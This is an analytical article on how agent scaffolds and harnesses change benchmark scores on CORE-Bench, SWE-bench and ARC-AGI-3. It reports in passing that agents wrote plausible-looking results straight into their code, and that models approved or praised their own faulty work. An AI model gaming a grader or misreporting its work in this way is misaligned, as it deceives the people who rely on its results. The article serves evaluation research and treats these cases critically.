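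The HAL team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted them on eight such tasks. They removed another task because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer works. Adding eight passes to the original 35 would give 43 out of 44, or 97.7%, with one failure. But the leaderboard score is 95.5%, or 42 out of 44, and Kapoor mentioned two remaining failures in the announcement. The counts would match if the removed task had been among the original 35 passes, or if one of the eight had already passed. The one-task discrepancy doesn't affect the overall picture.

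These faults had been in the benchmark from the start, but they barely lowered weak agents' scores. Suppose eight of 44 tasks have this fault and are as hard as the rest on average. An agent that can solve 20% of tasks, about the best result when the benchmark came out, would lose 1.6 tasks on average, or less than 4 points. An agent that can solve 95% would lose 7.6 tasks, or 17 points. Strong agents also find correct methods that the benchmark's designers did not expect, and Opus 4.5 often did so in Claude Code.

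The leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score, 95%, only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. This score is not comparable with the 42% or with other models' scores, some of which would probably also rise if corrected by hand. Checking only the failed tasks can also raise a score but never lower it. Kapoor and colleagues had earlier found agents on CORE-Bench writing plausible-looking results directly into their code, and an automatic grader may accept some of these.

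### Tuned models or harmful instructions

Kapoor's announcement offers two possible explanations for the gap between scaffolds, and says that the team is unsure.

One possible explanation for the gap is that Anthropic tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, perhaps by training them inside it. If developers commonly do this, a neutral scaffold will understate each company's models, and by different amounts. Kapoor also expects such tuning to give AI companies an advantage over independent developers, who can adapt their scaffolds to a model but can't retrain the model to suit their scaffolds.

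The two 4.5 models gained the most from Claude Code. But Sonnet 4, from May 2025, also gained 6 tasks, while Opus 4.1, released three months later, gained none. Tuning of the 4.5 series would not explain that difference, although the difference is small enough to be chance. METR's result also suggests that Opus 4.5 can do well on at least some kinds of task without Claude Code. All four models that HAL lists for Claude Code are Anthropic's, so the leaderboard can't show whether a rival's model would have gained as much.

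The other explanation is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hold back more capable models. A strong model might, for example, have a better way to find the right figure than opening five files for every question. If so, Opus 4.5 should do better in a scaffold without these instructions. HAL has one, a generalist agent that also uses smolagents but has the same general-purpose prompts and tools for every benchmark. On HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, the model scores 33% in the generalist agent and 31% at the high reasoning setting, both below its 42% in CORE-Agent.

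This counts against the idea that the task-specific hints caused most of the gap. The evidence is not conclusive, because the generalist agent may lack something else that CORE-Agent provides, and a difference of four or five tasks could be chance. But removing the hints would have to add about 16 tasks to explain the whole gap, and these scores give no sign of an effect that large.

Claude Code may also simply be better software for this job than either of HAL's scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues analysed logs from earlier models and found that agents almost always had at least one failed tool call during a CORE-Bench run. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across three benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, agents met an obstacle in the software or environment, such as a missing file or an unavailable code library. The researchers could not tell whether the agents would have succeeded if these problems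 had been fixed. If better tools are the main reason for the gap, Opus 4.1 should have benefited from them too, unless its 51% in CORE-Agent was a lucky run.

### Separating the explanations

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code changes the prompts, tools, memory and control loop at once, so an experiment would need to change them separately to isolate their effects. The most direct test of the hints is to run both Opus models in CORE-Agent and Claude Code, each with and without CORE-Agent's task-specific hints. If the hints hold back stronger models, removing them from CORE-Agent should help Opus 4.5 much more than Opus 4.1, and adding them to Claude Code should hurt Opus 4.5 more.

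To test for tuning, evaluators could keep what Claude Code's tools do but change their names and input formats. A model's score should then fall if it depends on familiarity with the interface, but stay about the same if it benefits from well-designed tools. Evaluators could also run other companies' models in Claude Code. If those models gained as much as Opus 4.5, good design would be the likelier cause. Only Anthropic could test the effect of training directly, by comparing versions of a model trained with and without Claude Code.

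With a single run of each version on 45 tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so evaluators could distinguish only effects of around 20 points or more from chance. To detect smaller effects, they would need to repeat the runs, compare results task by task and, ideally, add more papers.

### The private test set and the leaderboard

The benchmark's developers had prepared a private test set from different papers, to use once an agent passed 80%, and Kapoor announced in December 2025 that they would open it for evaluation. The HAL leaderboard lists no results from it. Such results would show whether the 95% score holds on papers that nobody had used to test agents before, which matters partly because Opus 4.5 might have seen some of the public test papers or their answers in training. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gap between scaffolds,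 however, since the model could have used them in CORE-Agent too.

HAL's original policy was to run every model in the same standard scaffolds, because the team assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled. Kapoor conceded in the announcement that this assumption may no longer hold. The team considered looking for scaffolds that suit particular models and asking outside developers for strong ones. Kapoor also called on AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind every published score. According to Princeton University's *HAL* home page, the team has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard and now focuses on measuring agents' reliability. The CORE-Bench page still lists Carlini's Claude Code results next to those from CORE-Agent, but only for the four Claude models.

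## Coding agents: commands and workflow steps that newer models stopped needing

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code changed everything around the model at once. Developers of coding agents have also tested smaller changes, such as removing one command or swapping only the tool that edits files. These experiments come closer to showing which parts of a scaffold newer models can do without, but most lack at least one of the four runs needed to show that a method has aged.

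### SWE-agent's commands for GPT-4 Turbo

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can resolve real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and the text of the issue, and passes if the project's tests succeed after its changes. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold built for this benchmark around GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had found that models struggled in an ordinary Linux shell, which has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and gives no feedback on a bad edit.

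SWE-agent keeps the shell and adds its own commands. To change a condition in a 3,093-line file, for example, the model first opens the file at the right place. A viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines and how many more lie above and below. The model then sends `edit 404:407` and the new code. A linter, a program that detects syntax errors, checks the result. If it finds a serious error, SWE-agent discards the edit and returns an error message. Otherwise, SWE-agent makes the change and shows the new version.

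Yang and colleagues designed these commands by reading GPT-4 Turbo's attempts at a few development tasks to see where it had trouble. They then changed one component at a time and ran the model on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. With the complete scaffold, the model solved 18.0% of them.

| Component | Weakness it addressed | Change tested | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that replaces a range of lines | The model rewrote whole files or used awkward shell commands | No edit command | 10.3% |
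| Linter that rejects faulty edits | The model kept re-editing code it had broken | No linter | 15.0% |
| Search that lists up to 50 matches | Shell searches were slow or returned many irrelevant lines | No search commands | 15.7% |
| Same search | Same weakness | Matches shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer with 100 lines | Too much text distracted the model | Whole file shown | 12.7% |
| Same viewer | Same weakness | 30 lines shown | 14.3% |
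| Older outputs cut to one line each | Old outputs filled the context and went out of date | Full history kept | 15.0% |
| Worked demonstration | The model had not seen the commands before | No demonstration | 16.3% |

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points if the runs are treated as independent. The true error is probably smaller because every version ran on the same tasks. The two largest losses, 7.7 and 6.0 points, are more than chance would usually produce, but the losses of 2 or 3 points could be noise.

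Even with the linter, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks included at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

GPT-4 Turbo did better with no special search tool than with one that Yang and colleagues had copied from editors made for people. That tool showed matches one at a time, and the model often stepped through all of them until it used up its cost budget or context window. A badly chosen tool could therefore lower the same model's score in 2024 too.

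The paper reports a 10.7-point advantage for SWE-agent over a plain shell agent, but that shell agent was not given a demonstration. With one, it solved 11.0%, so the advantage was 7 points. Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% in SWE-agent, but the researchers did not run it in the plain shell or repeat the component tests with it. The table therefore shows what helped GPT-4 Turbo, and it is unclear how much of this applied even to other models of the time.

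### A plain shell in about 100 lines

About a year later, the same team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is roughly 100 lines of Python. It runs a simple loop like ReAct's, with the shell as the model's only tool. It has no special viewer, search, edit command or linter, and it keeps old outputs in the history in full. Each command runs in a fresh process, so a change of folder does not carry over to the next one.

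The mini-swe-agent developers write on their project page that more capable models have made much of their earlier work on tools and interfaces unnecessary. They now recommend this small agent as the default, and the original SWE-agent mainly for people who want to experiment with different tools or ways of shortening the history.

Later scores support the view that newer models no longer need special commands. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% in mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which people have checked are solvable, so special commands could add at most 3 points. Some of the success may come from memory, since the research organisation Epoch AI rates as high the risk that models saw these problems in training. But GPT-4 Turbo could have seen many of the same public projects, and it solved only 11.0% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks in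 a plain shell.

Opus 5 can evidently manage without SWE-agent's commands on this benchmark. To find out whether the commands would hinder it, someone would have to run Opus 5 in the original SWE-agent. A viewer limited to 100 lines might slow down a model that can read a whole file, or it might make no difference.

The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models on equal terms, but Vals AI observes that models with high scores in this set-up tend to be good with the shell and standard command-line tools. A model trained mostly with a dedicated file editor may therefore score lower than it would with that editor.

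### Scaffold spreads on SWE-bench Verified

In their June 2026 survey, Guo and colleagues collected public scores on SWE-bench Verified. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those for an entry labeled "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5" ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, excluding Anthropic's own score of 80.9%. Both ranges mix different models, so the narrower range for the newer entry may not mean that scaffolds matter much less for newer models.

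The 33.6% comes from a SWE-agent entry dated June 2024. In October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded model under the same name, and the news site PPC Land reported that its score rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. Anthropic tested all the models in its comparison with the same scaffold, so the model upgrade probably accounts for nearly all of that rise. The June version solved only one more task out of 500 in SWE-agent (33.6%) than in Anthropic's scaffold (33.4%).

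If all the other entries used the October version, that version's range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 4.6 points, compared with 4.4 points for the two Opus models. Most of the apparent narrowing then disappears.

Anthropic's scaffold gives the model a short prompt, a shell and a file-editing tool, and lets the model decide how to proceed. It is based on the SWE-agent framework but doesn't use the commands described above. The survey's label "SWE-agent + tools" appears to refer to this scaffold, since both list the same score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A table that separates the models is more useful.

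| Model | Plain shell (mini-SWE-agent) | Shell and editing tool ("SWE-agent + tools") | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | not listed | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | not listed | 77.6% |

The editing tool's advantage over the plain shell falls from 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4, as one would expect if newer models needed the tool less. However, the drop from 10.4 to 5.6 has a standard error of about 4 points, and the trend covers only two generations because Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 belong to the same one, so it could be chance. The runs may also differ in prompts and reasoning settings.

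Opus 4.5 scored only 0.8 points higher, or four more tasks, in OpenHands than in the plain shell, although OpenHands is a much larger scaffold with file editing, web browsing and a Python environment. Changing the reasoning setting made a bigger difference. In the plain shell, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium reasoning. A scaffold can also add fewer points to a score near 77% than to one near 50%, but Opus 5 later reached 97% in the plain shell, so the benchmark still had solvable tasks left.

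A plain shell appears to have been nearly as good as OpenHands for Opus 4.5 on this benchmark. The figures don't support a general claim that scaffolds have stopped mattering. Opus 5's scores on Terminal-Bench 4 differed widely across five harnesses, which is evidence against that claim.

GPT-4o scored much higher in Agentless (38.8%) than in SWE-agent (23.2%). Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, writing a repair and checking it, rather than letting the model choose its next action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% in Agentless, only 1.8 points more than in Anthropic's scaffold, where the model chose its own steps.

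This suggests that the fixed sequence compensated for GPT-4o's difficulty directing its own work. Anthropic reports that the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried different solutions instead of repeating the same mistake. But Agentless was compared with a different scaffold in each case, so the two gaps can't be compared directly. GPT-4o might have done better in Anthropic's scaffold than in SWE-agent.

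### Swapping only the edit tool

An agent can work out the right change and still fail to write it in a form that the edit tool accepts. Coding agents use several formats for this:

- **Line range:** the model gives the first and last line numbers and the new text, as in SWE-agent.
- **String replacement:** the model repeats the old text exactly and then gives the new text, as in Claude Code.
- **Patch:** the model writes a block of removed and added lines that follows strict rules, as in OpenAI's Codex.

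String replacement fails if the model gets one space wrong or if the text to be replaced occurs more than once in the file. A patch fails if the model breaks one of the format's rules. A model trained on one format may produce it reliably but still make these mistakes in another. After a failed edit, the model either tries again, which uses up tokens and turns, or gives up.

When Anthropic built its scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it tried several edit formats and found string replacement the most reliable, but it did not publish the comparison. The security researcher Can Bölük (2026) ran a controlled experiment, reported in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. He tested 16 models with three edit tools in the open-source coding agent he maintains, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged.

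Two of the tools used patches and string replacement. The third, hashline, was his own invention. When the model reads a file, each line comes with its number and a short code calculated from its content, such as `2:f1`. To change that line, the model refers to `2:f1` and gives the new text. If the file has changed since then, the code normally no longer matches and the tool rejects the edit. This is close to SWE-agent's line numbers, with an added check that the line's content matches what the model read.

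For each of 180 tasks, Bölük took a file from the code of React, a web programming library, and introduced a small bug, such as a swapped operator or a missing check. The model received a plain description of the bug, often including the names of the file and function, and had to fix it. A program then compared the result with the original file. Every model attempted every task three times with each tool.

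Patches were the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Hashline did at least as well as string replacement for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1's success rate rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with hashline. Grok 4 Fast used 61% fewer output tokens with hashline because it no longer kept retrying failed edits.

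A change of 61.6 points on 180 tasks can't be chance. Smaller gains are less certain. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, 5 points more than with the format closest to Google's own, but a single score of that size has a standard error of about 3 points. Bölük also designed the winning format. His tasks mostly test whether a model can make a small, clearly described change, so the effect would probably be smaller on tasks where finding the bug is the hard part. The grader could also reject a correct fix that differed from the original code.

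The failure rates fit the idea that models do badly in formats they were not trained on, but patches may also be harder to write. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how much training each model had in each format, which developers rarely publish. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* offers some indirect support for the first explanation. Bloop, which makes a coding agent, got its best result with Claude Sonnet 4 after removing its own tools and keeping only two that, according to Bloop, Anthropic had trained the model to use.

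Bölük tested only models that were current at the time, so his experiment shows how badly a format can fit a model, but not that the fit gets worse over time. An older result that he cites comes closer to showing that. In tests by the Aider project, which develops another coding agent, a new format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5 scored only 19% in the new format because it could not reliably write valid edits, so GPT-4 Turbo led by 40 points. If GPT-3.5 scored at least 19% in the old format, GPT-4 Turbo led by at most 7 points there, and an evaluator who had kept that format would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

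### Resets, sprints and reviewers in Anthropic's harness

Anthropic's engineers added context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because compaction alone didn't stop the model from rushing to finish. But resets made the harness slower and more complicated, and each new agent depended on the quality of the notes it received.

The engineers dropped the resets for Opus 4.5 and went back to compaction based on their own observation of the model's behaviour. They published no scores comparing runs with and without resets. Anthropic's post on managed agents describes the habit as gone, but its post on harness design says that Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" it.

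The later harness, which builds whole applications over several hours, has three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the application. An evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would, looks for faults and sends the work back if it falls below a set standard.

| Component | Weakness it addressed | What the engineer did for Opus 4.6 |
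|---|---|---|
| Sprints, each covering one feature | Models lost track of long projects | Removed them |
| Evaluator | Models praised their own faulty work | Moved it from the end of each sprint to the end of the build |
| Planner | Models started coding at once and attempted too little | Kept it |

The first version of the harness used Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. An engineer gave a single agent the same request for comparison. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, an article about the work, reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took 6 hours and cost $200. The game in the single agent's program did not respond to the controls, while the one in the harness's program was playable, though a wall blocked the way through one level.

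The comparison included only one run of each setup, and the harness run cost more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the harness's structure. A single agent with a $200 budget might have found and repaired the broken controls.

The evidence for removing the sprints is weaker still. The engineer asked the harness with Opus 4.6 to build a music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. But Opus 4.5 had built a different application, and the post describes no run of Opus 4.6 with sprints on the same request. The engineer also judged the results himself by using the programs. Opus 4.6 could therefore produce a working application without sprints, but sprints might have made it better or worse.

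Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably by itself, and the engineer found the evaluator an unnecessary expense for those parts. On harder parts, the evaluator still found serious gaps. In the music program, users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button captured no sound. The generator had missed these problems, and it fixed faults after the evaluator reported them.

The evaluator also needed a lot of tuning. In early runs it found real faults, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer read its logs for decisions he disagreed with and changed its prompt over several rounds. Someone who tested only the first version of such a component might wrongly conclude that the model did not benefit from it.

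Earlier models could not reliably handle several working environments at once, so Anthropic built its managed agents with the harness and a single environment in one container, an isolated space for running software. As models improved, this setup limited what they could do, and a container failure could also lose the whole session. Anthropic then separated the parts so that it could replace each one without rebuilding the rest. It reports large improvements in response time, but no measurement of how the change affected task success.

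### Tools and instructions that newer models still need

Minimal scaffolds compare less favourably on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the leaderboard entries that Guo and colleagues collected, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. The entries may differ in prompts and budgets, so the scaffold might not account for the whole 15.7-point gap. Still, an evaluator who switched to a minimal scaffold because of the SWE-bench results could have considerably understated GPT-5's ability on this benchmark.

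Some instructions make up for missing information rather than a weakness in the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that its prompt tells models not to modify the project's tests because the grader runs the original ones. A model that renamed a function and updated the tests to match could write sound code and still fail. Even a more capable model can't work out this rule from the issue alone, and it may be more likely to attempt this kind of thorough change.

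## ARC-AGI-3: test software that discarded the model's reasoning

The coding scaffolds differed mainly in the commands and instructions they gave a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, large differences in score come from what the harness lets a model remember between moves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a harness that kept only the model's visible replies, and 99.9% in one that summarised old messages and also kept the model's private reasoning.

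### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games: 25 public, 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and 55 private for a competition. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts.

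Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In cd82, one of the games discussed in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to copy the picture shown in the top left corner. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two finished.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the model finishes it in a actions, then

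level score = (h / a)²

ARC Prize caps the score for each level slightly above 1 and gives nothing for an unfinished level. A model that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level gets a quarter of the credit for it, and ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15, so a model that finishes the first two levels as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%.

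Forgetting a rule therefore lowers a model's score most in the later levels, which carry most of the points and combine rules from the earlier ones. The model has to use extra actions there to find the rule again.

### One turn in the official harness

ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model to win and to reply with an action, and promised that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn". For a reasoning model, the reply is only what it writes after its private reasoning. A turn of cd82 might go like this:

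1. The harness sends the prompt, the record of earlier frames and replies, and the current frame.
2. The model reasons privately. It notices that the third key turned the container, and guesses that it has to copy the picture in the corner.
3. The model writes a short visible reply, perhaps a note that the third key turns the container, and ends with its next action.
4. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply and the new frame to the record. It discards the private reasoning, including the guess about the goal.
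5. If the record has grown beyond 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

On the next turn, the model can see what it did but has to work out again why. A fuller note would have helped, but to write one, the model has to predict what it will need later.

The 175,000-character record holds at most 42 frames, assuming each of a frame's 4,096 cells takes at least one character. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper mentions a level that takes about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the first moves of that level before even an efficient player had finished it.

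### OpenAI's test on the public games

ARC Prize at first attributed the low scores of GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%) to limits of the models. It analyzed their games and found that both noticed what single actions did but failed to build a correct theory of the whole game. GPT-5.5 kept reopening the question of what kind of game it was playing. A model that lost its reasoning after every move might well behave like this. Other mistakes are harder to attribute to the harness. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished a level with a wrong idea of what a click did and kept that idea on the next level, so forgetting was not the problem there.

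The analysis prompted OpenAI to look at attempts by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reports the results after the company's researchers rebuilt the harness on its Responses API and turned on two settings. Retained reasoning kept the model's private reasoning available on later turns, and compaction took the place of dropping old messages.

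On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI attributes the drop in tokens to shorter reasoning before each move, since the model could build on what it had already worked out. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so comparing it with the 38.3% would mix the effect of changing the harness with the effect of changing the games. The difference in games is hard to adjust for. The paper calls the public set materially easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* calls it harder than the semi-private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games in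 the official harness.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. Opus 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.6 Sol five days earlier, and the post advises developers to use OpenAI's own API. OpenAI says its models do badly without their earlier reasoning because it trains and deploys them with that reasoning retained. That is plausible, but OpenAI measured the two settings only together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing reasoning from the effect of losing old messages.

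### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize then ran its own comparison using OpenAI's next flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September on the day the model launched, gives scores on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and lets the model carry forward only the notes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own context-management features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

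| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

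The Provider Adapter gave a higher score and a lower cost at every effort level. Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter, counting only the combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses. This independent test supports OpenAI's main claim and covers games that OpenAI could not tune its settings on.

It is unclear whether the Standard harness lowers newer models' scores more than older ones'. At maximum effort, Astra gained 36 points from the change of harness and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25, but they played different sets of games, and Astra had almost reached the top of the scale. To settle the question, an evaluator would need to test both models in both harnesses on the same games.

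The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. The two models differ by 55 points when both use the Standard harness. The other 37 points of the 92-point gap come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter.

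### Why no reasoning beat low effort

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and only 17.5% at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this.

Luck could have played a part, because ARC Prize runs each setting once, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 17.7 points. With 55 games, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most about 8 points if the runs are independent, so the gap is a little more than twice that. The true error is probably smaller, since both settings played the same games. But this gap stands out partly because it is the oddest in the table, and results picked out afterwards for being surprising are more often flukes.

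Low effort does not seem to make Astra too weak for the games, since it scored 98.0% at that setting in the Provider Adapter. A spending limit is also an unlikely cause, since all twelve Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 cap that ARC Prize's policy sets for a run.

More likely, the effort setting changes where Astra does its thinking. With reasoning turned off, it may work through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that work would move into the private reasoning, which the harness deletes. More effort would then help again because the model reasons well enough to reconstruct what it has lost. If this is right, the Standard harness suits older chat models, which do all their thinking in the reply, and is less suited to a model that does even a small amount of private reasoning.

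The costs are compatible with this account. The run without reasoning was the most expensive, which would make sense if the model wrote long replies and reread them on every turn, though it may have just played for longer. ARC Prize publishes replays, so researchers could check whether the visible replies shrink between the two settings. A more direct test would be to copy the private reasoning into the visible record at low effort and see whether the score recovers.

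The bottom row of the table is also relevant to OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning turned off, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain, yet it still gained 61.5 points in the Provider Adapter. Most of that gain probably came from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

### Summaries, notes and retained reasoning

In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate these effects using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He started with a close copy of the Standard harness and changed it in steps towards the Provider Adapter. The copy contained an explicit invitation to include any useful context in the reply, which is clearer than the wording in the April paper.

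| Configuration | When the context fills up | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Drops the oldest turns | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summaries with notes | Summarises | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summaries without notes | Summarises | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarises | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing truncation with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses without sending back any private reasoning. When Lencevicius removed the invitation to take notes, the score fell by 27 points. When he then added retained reasoning, it rose by 36. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore partly substitute for each other, but he did not test them together.

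These rough figures come from four public games, with one counted run per configuration, and Lencevicius chose games where the published gap was already large. Results also varied widely between games. In SB26, all three configurations with summaries scored 100 and the Standard one scored 5.4, while in R11L none of the four scored above 14.3. Two runs of the same game in the Standard configuration scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also replaced one run after a technical failure, and counting the original run instead reduces the gain from retained reasoning from 36 points to 22. The benefit of summaries is better supported than the benefit of retained reasoning, at least for this model.

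Published runs of the same model on all 25 public games show a similar pattern. In the Standard harness, it cleared 39 of the 47 first and second levels it reached, but only 15 of the 26 levels it reached from the fourth onwards. In the Provider Adapter, it cleared 47 of 50 and 63 of 75 respectively. The gap between the two setups is wider on later levels, as one would expect if memory is the problem. But Lencevicius warns that these rates largely reflect where each run stopped, since a model that fails a level never reaches the next.

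He also built a simpler test in which a model sees a fact and later has to choose the matching option out of ten. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna always chose correctly when the harness kept the full history. When the harness had dropped the fact, the model still scored 100% if it could look the fact up again, but 7.5% if it could not. When invited to take notes, it scored 28.5%. It had written down the needed fact in only 21.5% of the attempts, and in those it always answered correctly. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast between facts it could and could not look up again.

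A model that has permanently lost a fact must fail such a test, so the low score is expected. Truncation did not reduce success when the model could still get the information it needed. In ARC-AGI-3, the model can see the current board at any time, but it cannot look up a conclusion it reached twenty moves ago. Truncation also raised costs in the truncation test, to between 2.9 and 4.0 times those of keeping the full history. Providers charge less for the part of a prompt they have recently processed, and dropping the oldest turns changes the start of the prompt, which loses much of that discount. This may be one reason Astra's Standard runs were so expensive.

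There is less independent evidence on the effect of discarding reasoning alone. Lencevicius planned to test it in the simpler setting, but stopped because the model he wanted to use reasoned too little at the steps that mattered. He cites an experiment by Mehta and Datta in which dropping old history cut the success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks from 56.7% to 22.0%, but that experiment, too, concerns the history as a whole. He also cites an argument that earlier reasoning matters less once its results exist in code or files. If so, discarding it should do less damage in coding tasks than in these games, where a model without tools can record its conclusions only in its replies.

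### A common interface or each developer's settings

ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same conditions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to approach a new task without outside help designed for that task. A minimal interface also limits how much human ingenuity the test software can add, and it means small developers don't have to offer special features to get a fair result.

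OpenAI replies that an evaluation always measures a model together with its settings, and that the most informative settings are the ones people use. On this view, a harness that deletes the model's reasoning is testing it in a setup that OpenAI neither trained it for nor sells. Developers who build products with these models will normally leave the two settings on, so the higher score better indicates the performance they would get.

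The Standard harness treats all models the same way but affects them differently. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results from December, gives these later scores. It doesn't include an adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2, so the one in the table comes from ARC Prize's *Results* list.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 points |
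| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by 2 in the Provider Adapter. The list doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but that score is far above its Standard result. It is also hard to tell which model is better when scores are so close to 100%. The Standard harness now has a practical advantage for ranking the strongest models because their scores are still spread out there, though part of the spread may come from how well each model takes notes.

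Models tested with the same software may also differ in how well they were prepared for the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. No choice of harness could correct for training on similar puzzles, though the smaller improvement doesn't prove that such training took place.

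ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's July post. According to The Decoder, he accepts general API settings that are available to all of a developer's customers and weren't created for ARC-AGI-3, but he rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. Retained reasoning and compaction are acceptable under these criteria. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, but he finds this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

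ARC Prize's policy now allows both harnesses and reports their results separately, with labels. This avoids a choice between fixed and tuned elicitation, but only if the labels appear with the scores wherever they are cited. The *Results* list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 is listed at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. A reader who sees only that column will make the comparison that TNW had to correct.

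### Harnesses built for the games

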